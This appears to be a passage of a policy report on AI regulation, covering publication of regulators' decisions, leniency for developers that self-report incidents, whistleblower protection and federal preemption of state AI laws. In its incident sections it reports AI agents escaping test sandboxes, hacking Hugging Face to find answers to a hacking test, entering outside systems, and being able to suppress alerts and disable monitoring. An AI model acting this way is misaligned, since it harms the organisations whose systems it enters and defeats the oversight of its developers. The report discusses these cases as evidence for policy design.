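Banks also learned to prepare for the tests. Marcia Cornett and colleagues found that the tested banks raised their capital ratios in the quarter when a test began and then let them fall. A developer could likewise tune a model for a test if it knows the government will publish the results, so officials would need to keep some of the questions secret.

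Publishing the result of a lax test can be worse than publishing nothing. In July 2010 European regulators announced that Ireland's two largest banks had passed a stress test. Four months later Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

The most useful evidence comes from American bank regulators, who have had to publish their formal enforcement orders since 1989. Anya Kleymenova and Rimmy Tomy found that regulators issued more orders and intervened sooner once they had to publish. The change was stronger in counties where more people read newspapers, which suggests that officials were responding to public pressure. But the orders also contained more stock wording, uninsured deposits fell at the banks named, and failing banks failed faster. Congress changed much else in bank regulation in 1989, so publication may not explain all of these results.

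The requirement covers orders that regulators issue, and the Fed had never issued a formal order against Silicon Valley Bank. California's AI law has the same gap. If the Attorney General sues a developer, the lawsuit will be public, but if officials read a worrying report and do nothing, no one outside will know.

### The surveillance court and secret law

Congress created the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court in 1978 to approve national security surveillance inside the United States. Its judges usually hear only from the government, because targets who knew about the surveillance could evade it.

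In 2001 Congress let the government obtain business records that were relevant to a terrorism investigation. In 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court accepted that this law covered the records of nearly all Americans' phone calls, though not their content. None of its judges wrote an opinion explaining that reading until August 2013, two months after newspapers revealed the programme using documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a contractor. In 2015 a federal appeals court held that the law had never authorised the programme.

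An investigator has good reason to hide whose phone records he wants, but that doesn't justify hiding how a court interprets the law. Citizens who don't know the interpretation can't ask their representatives to change the law. In 2011, Congress renewed the law behind a phone-records programme after the House Intelligence Committee had failed to circulate a Justice Department letter describing the programme to other members. Two years later, after the programme became public, the House came within 12 votes of ending it.

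The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 stopped the bulk collection and changed the court's procedures. When a case raises a new or significant legal question, judges should now normally appoint an outside advocate from a panel of at least five people with security clearances. The government must also review the court's significant opinions and publish as much of them as it can, or at least a summary.

The advocates have changed at least one important result. In 2018 they helped persuade the court that the FBI's rules for searching intercepted messages for information about Americans broke the law. A higher court agreed in 2019, the government published both opinions, and the FBI changed its rules.

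The court's advocates were less suited to finding factual mistakes. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general reported 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications to wiretap Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The court had appointed no advocate in his case, and an advocate who saw only the applications could not have noticed what the FBI had left out. The inspector general then examined 25 other files and found apparent errors in all of them. Officials later told the court that a wider sample of 29 applications contained 209 errors, and that they considered four of them material.

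An AI regulator could create secret law in the same way. The FRONTIER Act doesn't specify whether a catastrophic risk that is months away counts as "imminent." If the Commerce Department answered this in a private letter, like its unpublished June directive against Anthropic, other developers and the public would not know what the law allowed. A statute could require the department to publish every legal interpretation it relies on. This would reduce security only slightly, because an argument about the word "imminent" rarely reveals how a model works.

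Outside advocates would have a different job in AI cases than in the surveillance court. Surveillance targets are absent from that court, but a developer would usually be present to oppose an order against its model. The people the model might harm and the customers who depend on it would be absent, so an advocate for the public could argue for a stricter order or a narrower one. A legislature could also let the advocate challenge a refusal to act after an evaluator had reported a danger, a kind of case the surveillance court never hears.

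### Checking decisions the public can't see

Inspectors general can read secret files and question the officials who wrote them, so they are well placed to find cases in which a regulator knew of a danger and did nothing. The Commerce and Homeland Security departments, which would hold the halting powers under the two House bills, already have inspectors general. These inspectors would need staff who understand AI, and they should examine a random sample of decisions every year.

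Inspectors general are also vulnerable to dismissal. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them at once. A federal judge ruled that September that he had broken the law but declined to reinstate them. If Congress is worried about state abuse, it could give the same access to the AI regulator's files to the Government Accountability Office, which works for Congress and whose head the president can't dismiss.

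Legislators can cut an agency's budget or rewrite its powers, which no inspector can do, but secrecy can leave them unable to use what they learn. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller received a briefing on a secret surveillance programme and wrote to Vice President Dick Cheney that he could not evaluate it, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. In 2011 Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government had interpreted the law on business records, but he could not tell them what the interpretation was. Legislators who oversee an AI regulator would need technical advisers with security clearances even more than Rockefeller did. They would also need a way to ask somebody other than the regulator whether a fact must stay secret.

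Publishing after a delay suits technical details because most flaws stop being useful to attackers once developers fix them. The Fed's five-year delay would be too long for AI, since by then the models would be obsolete and many of the officials would have left. It would be better for the regulator to release the file a set time after the developer fixes the flaw, and to keep it secret for no more than perhaps a year unless an outside body approves an extension. Without this limit, a regulator that had neglected a flaw could keep its neglect secret for as long as the flaw remained.

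Published counts are easier to produce, but they can mislead. Between 1979 and 2012 the surveillance court received about 34,000 applications and rejected roughly a dozen. Critics concluded that it approved whatever the government wanted. Its presiding judge, Reggie Walton, replied in 2013 that over three months the judges had required substantive changes in 24 per cent of cases. The count of refusals left out these changes, though Walton's figure doesn't show whether they were important.

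An AI regulator should therefore track more than the number of halting orders it issues. It could publish how many reports and referrals it received, how many led to a warning, a fix or nothing, and how long each stayed open. Rosenbacke and colleagues also suggest counting the decisions that changed after somebody challenged them. Officials might issue trivial warnings to improve these numbers, so the inspector general would need to check the numbers against the files.

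Rosenbacke and colleagues also propose that the existence of a record should always be public, even when its content is secret. Under their plan, AI companies would publish a summary of each decision that states who made it and whether anyone challenged it, with a reason and a time limit for anything left out. The same rule would work for a regulator. People could not have asked to read the surveillance court's 2006 decision on phone records, because they didn't know the court had made it. With a public list of decisions, a journalist could request a particular file, and a legislator could ask why it has been closed for three years.

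Sometimes even the existence of a decision is sensitive. If a regulator announces that it has restricted an unreleased model at a named company, rivals learn about the project, and attackers learn that the model has a serious flaw. American law deals with a similar problem by letting phone and internet companies report how many secret national-security demands they receive, but only in broad bands such as 0 to 499. An AI regulator might issue fewer than ten orders a year, so a band that wide would hide whether it had issued any. The regulator could instead list each order within days and name the company once it had fixed the flaw.

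## Do penalties make developers hide safety problems?

A regulator can publish figures only on the incidents it knows about, and developers usually know first. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports an allegation by California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, that by mid-November OpenAI had told the public about 27 occasions on which it lost control of its AI agents but had told his investigators about more than 80. No court has tested the claim. A company in that position has to weigh the consequences of disclosing incidents against the likely consequences of hiding them.

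### When reporting pays

The economist Gary Becker argued in *Crime and Punishment* (1968) that someone tempted to break a rule compares the gain with the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the punishment. If a regulator catches one violation in five and the fine is $1 million, the expected fine is $200,000.

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell added self-reporting to the economic model of law enforcement in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose the fine for a violation is $1 million and the regulator catches one violation in five, so staying silent costs a firm $200,000 on average. If the regulator charges firms that turn themselves in slightly less than $200,000, they save money by reporting. A violation still costs them about $200,000, so they have about as much reason as before to prevent one, and the regulator saves the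 cost of investigating them. Halving the fine for firms that report would not be enough, because they would pay $500,000, so the discount has to exceed 80 per cent.

A developer whose agents have broken into another company also has to think about lawsuits, lost customers and further investigations. Let L be the cost of these if the incident becomes public, F the normal fine, r the fine for a firm that reports, C an extra penalty for hiding the incident, and p the chance that somebody discovers it. Reporting is cheaper when

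r + L < p(F + C + L)

The table uses a made-up value of $5 million for L and the same $1 million fine, which is the most California can impose for one violation of SB 53.

| Rule | Chance of discovery | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the fine for firms that report | 20% | $5.5 million | $1.2 million |
| No fine for firms that report | 20% | $5 million | $1.2 million |
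| No fine, and a confidential report with a 10% chance of becoming public | 20% | $0.5 million | $1.2 million |
| No fine, and a $20 million penalty for hiding the incident | 20% | $5 million | $5.2 million |
| No fine, and a $5 million penalty for hiding the incident | 50% | $5 million | $5.5 million |

With these figures, forgiving the whole fine isn't enough to get a developer to report the incident, though it would be if lawsuits and lost trust cost less than $250,000. Confidentiality works much better, but it keeps the incident from the public. The other options are to punish concealment heavily or to make discovery more likely.

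The model leaves out moral motives and treats the firm as a single decision-maker. In practice, the manager who decides whether to disclose a problem may lose a bonus or a job over an incident that would barely affect the company's profits.

### Immunity for pilots and controllers

In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake on the same approach six weeks earlier, but United had warned only its own pilots. The FAA started a programme for reporting near misses in 1975. Pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could ground them, so NASA, which cannot punish them, took over the programme the next year.

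Under the Aviation Safety Reporting System, a pilot who reports a violation to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of it another way. The FAA can still put the violation on the pilot's record. NASA removes names before it shares the reports. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents or incompetence, and it excludes anyone the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years.

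NASA's aviation incident reporting program received about 400 reports a month in its early years and now receives more than 8,000 a month. Air traffic grew over the same period and filing became easier, so immunity for people who report can't explain all of the rise. No one knows how many incidents pilots still don't report.

Denmark's air traffic controllers filed about 15 safety reports a year until 2001, when parliament made it an offence not to report and promised those who did confidentiality and freedom from punishment. They filed more than 900 in the following year. Traffic could not have grown nearly that fast, but because the changes came together, the figures can't show how much of the increase came from leniency and how much from the threat of punishment for not reporting.

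Both schemes protect individuals, who often risk their own lives when something goes wrong. Offering the same deal to companies is riskier. In 2007 Southwest Airlines told the FAA that it had flown 46 planes on nearly 60,000 flights without compulsory checks for cracks. It reported under a programme that spares airlines a fine if they disclose a violation and stop it at once. An FAA supervisor let Southwest keep flying the planes for days afterwards. Two FAA inspectors exposed this, and the airline eventually agreed to pay $7.5 million. If regulators waive penalties without checking that a company has fixed the problem, the company may continue the violation.

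### Nuclear plants and polluters

American nuclear operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other plants spends roughly two weeks at each plant and grades it. The institute keeps the results from the public, but chief executives learn how their plants compare, and the industry's mutual insurer charges poor performers more.

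Automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than two by 1990. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules in those years, so peer review explains only part of the drop. The institute had criticised the management of Peach Bottom, the plant with the sleeping operators, well before the Commission shut it in 1987, but the owners had not fixed the problems. Confidential pressure from peers worked better when a regulator could act if it failed.

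As electricity companies did, AI developers share an interest in avoiding a disaster that would discredit them all. But they compete much more directly than those companies did, so a reviewer from a rival could learn something valuable.

The Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, in force since 1996, is the closest model for reducing penalties when developers report their own safety problems. A company that finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and corrects it can avoid the punitive part of the fine. If it found the violation by chance but meets the other conditions, that part is cut by 75 per cent. The agency can still recover whatever the company saved by breaking the law. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that caused serious harm, and individuals can still be prosecuted for crimes.

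Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico compared the violations companies reported under the policy with those the agency found on its own. The reported violations were mostly minor, and many concerned paperwork. Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that plants were more likely to report after a recent inspection or enforcement action, as the model predicts when p rises. In later work, they found that plants that reported went on to improve their compliance. Sarah Stafford found that hazardous waste sites that reported violations were less likely to be inspected later, so a company might report a minor violation to avoid an inspection that could uncover a serious one.

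These studies compare companies that chose to report with companies that did not, and the two groups may differ in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Still, the results suggest that companies offered a penalty discount report small problems more readily than large ones. They also suggest that discounts work best where inspectors are already active, but frontier AI has few inspectors so far.

### What developers disclosed in 2026

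Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an automated attacker had entered its systems. Its investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and concluded that the agent had apparently been looking for the answers to ExploitGym, a hacking test that OpenAI had given it. On 21 July, five days after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

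OpenAI could have expected Hugging Face to trace the attack eventually, so OpenAI's announcement is little evidence of what it would disclose if nobody else were likely to find out. A day earlier, it had reported that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. That report is somewhat better evidence of candour, though others could see the GitHub post.

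Anthropic then searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had got from an outside firm's test environment into real organisations' systems, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount. Some dated back to April, according to Anadolu. In the model's terms, OpenAI's announcement had raised the chance of discovery, because other victims now had reason to check their logs. It had also made confessing less damaging, because Anthropic would no longer be the first. But Anthropic may simply have learned where to look. Either way, its search shows that a developer can have records of serious incidents for months without knowing it.

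According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), California also alleges in its complaint that OpenAI's models accessed non-public data on Australian government websites in June, a month before the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 doesn't require a developer to warn the organisations whose systems its agents have entered, so a victim abroad has to rely on its own security staff or on the developer's willingness to tell it. A rule requiring prompt notice to victims would be useful even if the regulator kept its own report confidential, because victims could then change stolen passwords and look for further damage.

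OpenAI also disclosed an incident on 20 September, in which an agent escaped during training and reached an outside chatbot. According to the complaint, the company noticed within minutes, but the training run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened.

### What happened to the company that disclosed

In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios. A Federal Trade Commission official told Reuters on 30 September that the agency was investigating several AI companies, though Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the breach. Fifteen states demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's office in *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office subpoenaed OpenAI in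 October and sued it on 16 November.

California's lawsuit against OpenAI relies on the state's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. The state accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about safety, developing dangerous models without proper safeguards, stonewalling investigators and discouraging employees from speaking up, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). The state wants a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the conduct. OpenAI says the state has singled it out for a problem that every major developer has found.

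The fines could be small. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 losses of control against the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. If it counted every customer who saw a misleading statement, the total would be far larger. For a company this size, a court order controlling how it tests models could matter more than a fine of either size.

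Bonta's complaint draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures, including an October report that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A lawyer advising another developer could reasonably conclude that the developer should publish less. But Bonta also criticizes the gap between 27 public incidents and more than 80 private ones, so another lawyer might advise a client to publish everything at once.

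The events don't show that fear of penalties made OpenAI hide anything. The 80 cases are the company's own count of lost control during testing, and most may have been too minor to announce. The two figures may also use different definitions. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face attack, so the company did not risk a fine by staying silent about it. Developers that announced nothing may have had no incidents, not looked for them, or decided to keep quiet. KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such failures, and Meta has since found that its systems did something similar. How developers report incidents over the next year will be better evidence of the lawsuit's effect.

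### Which incidents developers must report

SB 53's reporting duty did not cover the Hugging Face attack because of a change to the bill. The version described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) covered any theft of a model's weights, as well as a loss of control that caused death, injury, or financial or property damage. The final law covers either kind of incident only if it causes death or injury. KQED attributes the gap partly to the law's exclusion of safety tests, but that exclusion applies only to a model that deceives its developer.

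| Rule | Loss of control a developer must report | Would it cover the Hugging Face attack? | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, draft of July 2025 | Any that causes death, injury or damage to money or property | Probably | Not yet set |
| SB 53 as enacted | Any that causes death or injury | No | $1 million per violation |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Listed incidents outside structured testing, in models offered to outsiders | Unclear | $2 million a day |
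| FRONTIER Act, July text | Any, even without harm | Probably | $1 million per violation per day |

Governor Newsom's expert panel recommended in November that California widen the duty to report and shorten the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. The wider duty matters more than the shorter deadline. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack a day after tracing it to its own agents, so it would have met either deadline. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have helped with the warning signs that OpenAI's engineers missed in May.

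A 48-hour deadline is still useful when an attack is continuing or other developers have the same flaw. But early reports will often be wrong, so a company should be able to correct one without penalty. The EU's code of practice sets the deadline by the kind of harm, with five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death.

Fines are a weak way to uncover near misses, because they have no victims and people outside the company seldom notice them. Suppose a near miss has a 2 per cent chance of being discovered, and reporting it would cost $500,000 in staff time and unwelcome attention. Getting caught would have to cost more than $25 million in total before reporting became the less expensive choice. NASA collects its near-miss reports by making reporting safe and easy, without fining people who stay silent. The FRONTIER Act's July text would cover many near misses, though Trahan's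 revision may change the penalties for hiding them.

Daily fines can also discourage late confessions. Under the July text, a developer that hid an incident for 100 days could owe $100 million. If it confessed, it would pay that sum plus the $5 million cost of publicity. If it stayed silent with a 20 per cent chance of discovery, its expected cost at that point would be about $21 million. A law could fix this by forgiving most of the accumulated fine for a developer that comes forward before anyone else reports the incident.

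### Lenient about the event, severe about concealment

The remedy that fits the model and the Danish experience is to reduce or waive the fine for an incident that a developer reports promptly, and to punish deliberate concealment much more heavily than the incident itself. This needn't make developers careless, because they would still have to repair the damage and pay for harm they caused.

Uber was punished severely for concealing a data breach. In 2016 hackers took data on 57 million of its customers and drivers. The company paid them $100,000 and told the public only a year later. It then paid $148 million to settle claims by every American state, and in 2022 a jury convicted its former security chief of obstructing an investigation and concealing a crime. Charging individuals helps deter managers whose interests differ from their company's. It also gives employees a reason to avoid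 writing things down, so investigators need access to system logs that employees can't edit.

Developers can also protect themselves by not looking for problems, which is the easiest defence if the law punishes only those who hide what they know. The EPA's policy addresses this by giving its largest penalty reduction to companies that search systematically. An AI law could go further and require developers to search their test records at set intervals, as Anthropic searched its own in July, and let an independent evaluator repeat the search on a random sample.

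Deciding which incidents to exclude from leniency is hard. Crimes and deliberate violations should clearly be excluded, but if a law also excludes every accident, as the aviation system does, developers will have no reason to report the worst events early. Excluding recklessness creates a similar problem. OpenAI has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its own researchers considered important, and a prosecutor could call that reckless. A company can't rely on a promise of leniency that depends on how a prosecutor later describes its conduct. A clearer rule would withdraw leniency when a developer missed a deadline to fix a specific flaw it had been warned about in writing. The reduced fine could also rise with the harm, as long as the fine for concealment was always higher.

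A promise of leniency binds only the authorities that make it. The FRONTIER Act would let state attorneys general opt in to receive incident reports and to enforce the Act's penalties, so a developer could be reporting to an office that may sue it. Aviation avoids this problem by having NASA collect safety reports from pilots, so that they don't go directly to the FAA. An AI law could likewise send reports to an office with no power to punish and bar every other agency from using the report itself as evidence. Investigators could still prove the same facts from logs and witnesses.

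Developers that report safety problems could still face private lawsuits even if the government is lenient. Congress could take away Hugging Face's right to sue OpenAI, but then an innocent company would pay for the developer's mistake. If Congress leaves that right in place, reporting will sometimes be very expensive, so government leniency can't persuade every developer to report.

### Whistleblowers

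Employees who report problems can make discovery more likely without more inspectors. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, more than the Securities and Exchange Commission or the auditors did. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, the figure was 41 per cent, against 14 per cent in other industries. Health care differs in other ways, but the gap suggests that rewards encourage employees to report fraud.

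In the model, if the chance of discovery is 20 per cent, the penalty for concealment must exceed $19 million to make reporting worthwhile. If whistleblowers raised that chance to 50 per cent, the penalty would only need to exceed $4 million.

SB 53 bars retaliation against employees who tell the authorities about a serious danger, but only if their job involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer who discovers a problem elsewhere in the company may not be protected. The bill's July 2025 version covered employees generally and some outside firms that assess risk, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Newsom's panel now recommends covering contractors and former employees, CalMatters reports. This matters because outside firms run some of the environments from which models have escaped, and people can often speak freely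 only after they leave a company.

The FRONTIER Act's July text would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but it omits the protections against retaliation in the draft it was based on. *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that an employee who reports an incident might then lose their job. Anthropic's draft bill would protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts. Utah's HB 286 would have given them a right to sue, but it died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

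Protection from dismissal may not be enough at a company whose staff hold valuable shares. Until 2024, departing OpenAI employees who refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists revealed it. The Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of penalties that exceed $1 million. The same share of SB 53's highest fine would be at most $300,000, which is little to an engineer with millions of dollars in shares. Rewards large enough to persuade such employees would therefore require larger fines for concealment, or a fund that doesn't depend on fines.

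Some whistleblowers may hold information that would be dangerous in public, such as a working method for getting past a model's safeguards. The law can protect them if they give it to a regulator with secure systems, without protecting its publication. Whistleblowers can also be mistaken, and the law would need to protect those who had reasonable grounds for concern, because employees who must be certain before speaking will usually wait too long.

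## Should there be one national rulebook or many state ones?

If a developer reports an incident under a federal promise of leniency, a state that made no such promise can still sue it. Congress could prevent this through preemption, which the Carnegie Endowment (2025) defines as overriding state laws with national standards. The Constitution gives valid federal law priority over state law, so the dispute is whether Congress should use this power on AI and how much room it should leave the states.

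### Floors and ceilings

Suppose Congress required large developers to have an outside audit every two years. Illinois will require one every year, and California requires none. If the federal rule were a floor, developers would need an audit every two years in California, and Illinois could keep its yearly requirement. If it were a ceiling, Illinois could not require audits more often than every two years. A moratorium goes further than a ceiling, because it stops states from enforcing their rules and puts no federal rule in their place.

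Legislators who want a strict ceiling can override any state rule that differs from the federal one. For example, a draft federal food bill would displace state requirements "not identical to" its own, which could void several states' limits on chemicals in food packaging, according to Legal 500's *The FRESH Act Could Upend The Patchwork Of State PFAS Laws* (2026).

A federal floor lets states set stricter rules, but someone has to decide which rule is stricter. Under the FRONTIER Act's July text, a developer is "large" if it has taken in more than $50 million over three years and spent at least $1 billion on AI. The state laws use only revenue, with a threshold of $500 million a year. A start-up with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in AI spending would be large only under the federal rule. A company with $600 million in yearly revenue that had spent $500 million on AI would be large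 only under the state laws. Neither set of rules is stricter for every company, so a court would have to compare them duty by duty.

Congress can also have a federal agency compare state rules with federal ones. Under federal workplace-safety law, a state may run its own programme if the Labor Secretary finds it at least as effective as the federal one, and about half the states do. Hung (2026) favours arrangements of this kind for AI, including federal baselines and waivers. The best-known waiver lets California set stricter emission standards for cars, which other states may copy, so carmakers face at most two sets of rules. A change of government can end state powers that depend on federal permission, as in June 2025, when Congress and President Trump revoked several of California's waivers.

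### Attempts to override state law since 2025

In 2025 Republicans in Congress tried to use a budget bill to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Center for American Progress (2025), a think tank that opposed the plan, recounts that Senator Ted Cruz's version dropped an exemption for criminal laws. After the Senate's parliamentarian raised concerns, Cruz tied the ban more closely to federal broadband grants. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Ten Years of Total Immunity* objected that the language would block even lawsuits by people injured or defrauded by an AI system. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium.

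That vote is weaker evidence against preemption than it looks, because the plan senators rejected offered no federal safety rules in exchange for giving up state laws. They did not vote on replacing state laws with a strong national law.

House leaders tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill and failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told the attorney general to form a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for broadband money left over after network construction, and it asked two federal commissions to consider ways of overriding state rules.

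Butler (2025), head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, argues in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* that an executive order can't cancel a state law. He adds that the Federal Communications Commission, which the order asks to consider a disclosure standard for AI models, has authority only over communications companies. He also doubts that the Justice Department could sue a state over such a law on its own. But a lawsuit can put pressure on a state even if it doesn't succeed. The department went to court over Colorado's AI law, and Colorado rewrote the law before any judge ruled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

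In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework for AI. The Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* reports that the framework would bar states from regulating AI development and from punishing developers for what other people do with their products. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children's safety, and would decide how their own governments buy and use AI.

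Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft in June that combined federal safety rules with a three-year ban on state laws about AI development, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports. Two hundred and three state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the ban.

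The FRONTIER Act, which the two representatives introduced in July, was narrower. Section 9(b) would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. According to a July summary from Rep. Trahan's office, the targets are the laws of California, New York and Illinois. But a state could argue that the word "new" exempts laws already in force.

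The clause would also have left some developers with no rules. In the text before the U.S. House of Representatives, the federal duties apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, but the ban on state rules covers the developers of any AI model. If a smaller model turned out to be dangerous, a state could not require its developer to report incidents, and the federal government would not. Officials could raise the federal threshold, which would widen this gap, but could not lower it.

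On 19 November Trahan published a summary of changes that would make Section 9(b) a floor, so that federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in place. Lau and colleagues report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. Trahan has not released the new wording, so it is not yet clear who would decide which law is more protective.

The July bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), and will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. They will have enough votes to write a floor into a House bill, but most bills need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Jung's *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* (2026) argued in June that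 overriding state laws would require support from both parties. Protecting them now does too. Keith reports that none of the three panellists at the December debate in Washington expected a comprehensive law within a year.

### The case for one rulebook

A company that operates nationwide has to track every state's definitions, deadlines and forms. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* argues that large firms with big legal departments can manage this but start-ups can't, so a patchwork of state laws protects incumbents. Jordan Crenshaw of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce cites a survey in which 65 per cent of small businesses were concerned about the costs of conflicting state and local AI laws.

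These complaints are about AI laws in general and apply less to the frontier laws. Those laws spare smaller developers the heaviest duties, and they are similar enough that a large developer can send nearly the same documents to three offices. That could change if more states legislate, and Democrats will take full control of six more state governments after the November elections.

Differing laws are a bigger problem when obeying one means breaking another. Matt Schruers, the trade-group head on the December panel, gave the example of online services that must verify users' ages in some places while other rules restrict the personal information they could use to do it. The frontier laws do not yet conflict. A developer that reports within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline. The laws would conflict if, for example, one state required a developer to publish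 an incident report that another required it to keep secret.

The strictest state can also end up setting a uniform rule for the whole country. An auditor can't examine a model only as it affects people in Illinois, so Illinois will in practice decide how often large developers are audited nationwide. Californians may welcome this, but they can't vote in Illinois. A federal ceiling would remove this problem by barring states from setting stricter rules, but a federal floor would not.

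The harm from a frontier model also crosses state lines. A state that hosts a developer gains tax revenue and jobs, but a pathogen or cyberattack created with the developer's model would hurt people everywhere, so the state's legislature has reason to regulate too little. In an emergency, several governments could give a company conflicting orders, such as to delete copies of a stolen model and to preserve them for investigators. States also lack most of the classified intelligence that might show whether an attack has begun.

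The most widely quoted number in this debate comes from Schruers's group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). Its *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* estimates that overriding state AI laws would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off from 2026 to 2035. Only $39 billion of that is savings on procurement. The other $561 billion is tax revenue from the growth that CCIA expects from faster AI adoption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

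The federal government collects roughly 17 per cent of national output in tax, so CCIA's estimate of $561 billion in revenue implies about $3.3 trillion in extra output. That is a little under 1 per cent of what the country is likely to produce over the decade. The estimate is right only if state AI laws would hold the whole economy back by that much, and the evidence for this is CCIA's own assumption about adoption and productivity. In another version of the analysis, the same economist, Trevor Wagener, put the total at no more than $269 billion, with up to $204 billion from tax, so the tax figure varies almost threefold between the two versions.

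The $600 billion estimate also covers state AI laws of every kind, and CCIA counted 131 enacted in 2025 alone. The three frontier laws place their main duties on a handful of companies, so they could account for only a small part of any saving. Budget estimates like this also leave out the harm that the laws prevent.

### Two overseers

In *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969), the political scientist Martin Landau defended overlap between government agencies, which reformers usually treat as waste. He argued that engineers duplicate parts, such as a car's braking circuits, because a system can then be more reliable than any of its components. He saw American federalism as useful duplication of the same kind.

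The benefit of having several regulators depends on how independent their mistakes are. If a federal agency and a state agency each miss 30 per cent of serious problems, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss 9 per cent (0.3 × 0.3). Now suppose both rely on the same company reports, which omit 20 per cent of the problems, and each independently overlooks one in eight of the problems that are reported. Each agency still misses 30 per cent, but together they miss about 21 per cent (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125²). Even fifty agencies reading the same reports would miss the 20 per cent that the reports omit.

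| How the two agencies work | Each misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 30% | 9% |
| From the same company reports | 30% | 21% |
| By accepting the same auditor's conclusions | 30% | 30% |
| Independently, but each relaxes because the other exists | 55% | 30% |

The state laws are closest to the second row. California, New York and Illinois will all receive reports that developers write about themselves, so another state that required the same reports would add little. Illinois's audits will add a source besides the developers, but few firms can do them, so a second state that required audits might get the same firm's conclusions. A state would contribute more by finding other sources of information, for example by protecting whistleblowers or inspecting test records itself.

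The last row of the table shows the objection that each overseer may relax because another exists. If each agency's miss rate rises from 30 to 55 per cent, two agencies together do no better than one careful agency. Scott Sagan made this objection about nuclear security in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), arguing that guards may shirk when they assume someone else will deal with a threat. In 1994 two American fighters shot down two American helicopters over Iraq, killing 26 people, while the crew of a radar plane responsible for directing the fighters watched and did not intervene. Scott Snook, who studied the case, partly blamed the way responsibility was spread over so many people.

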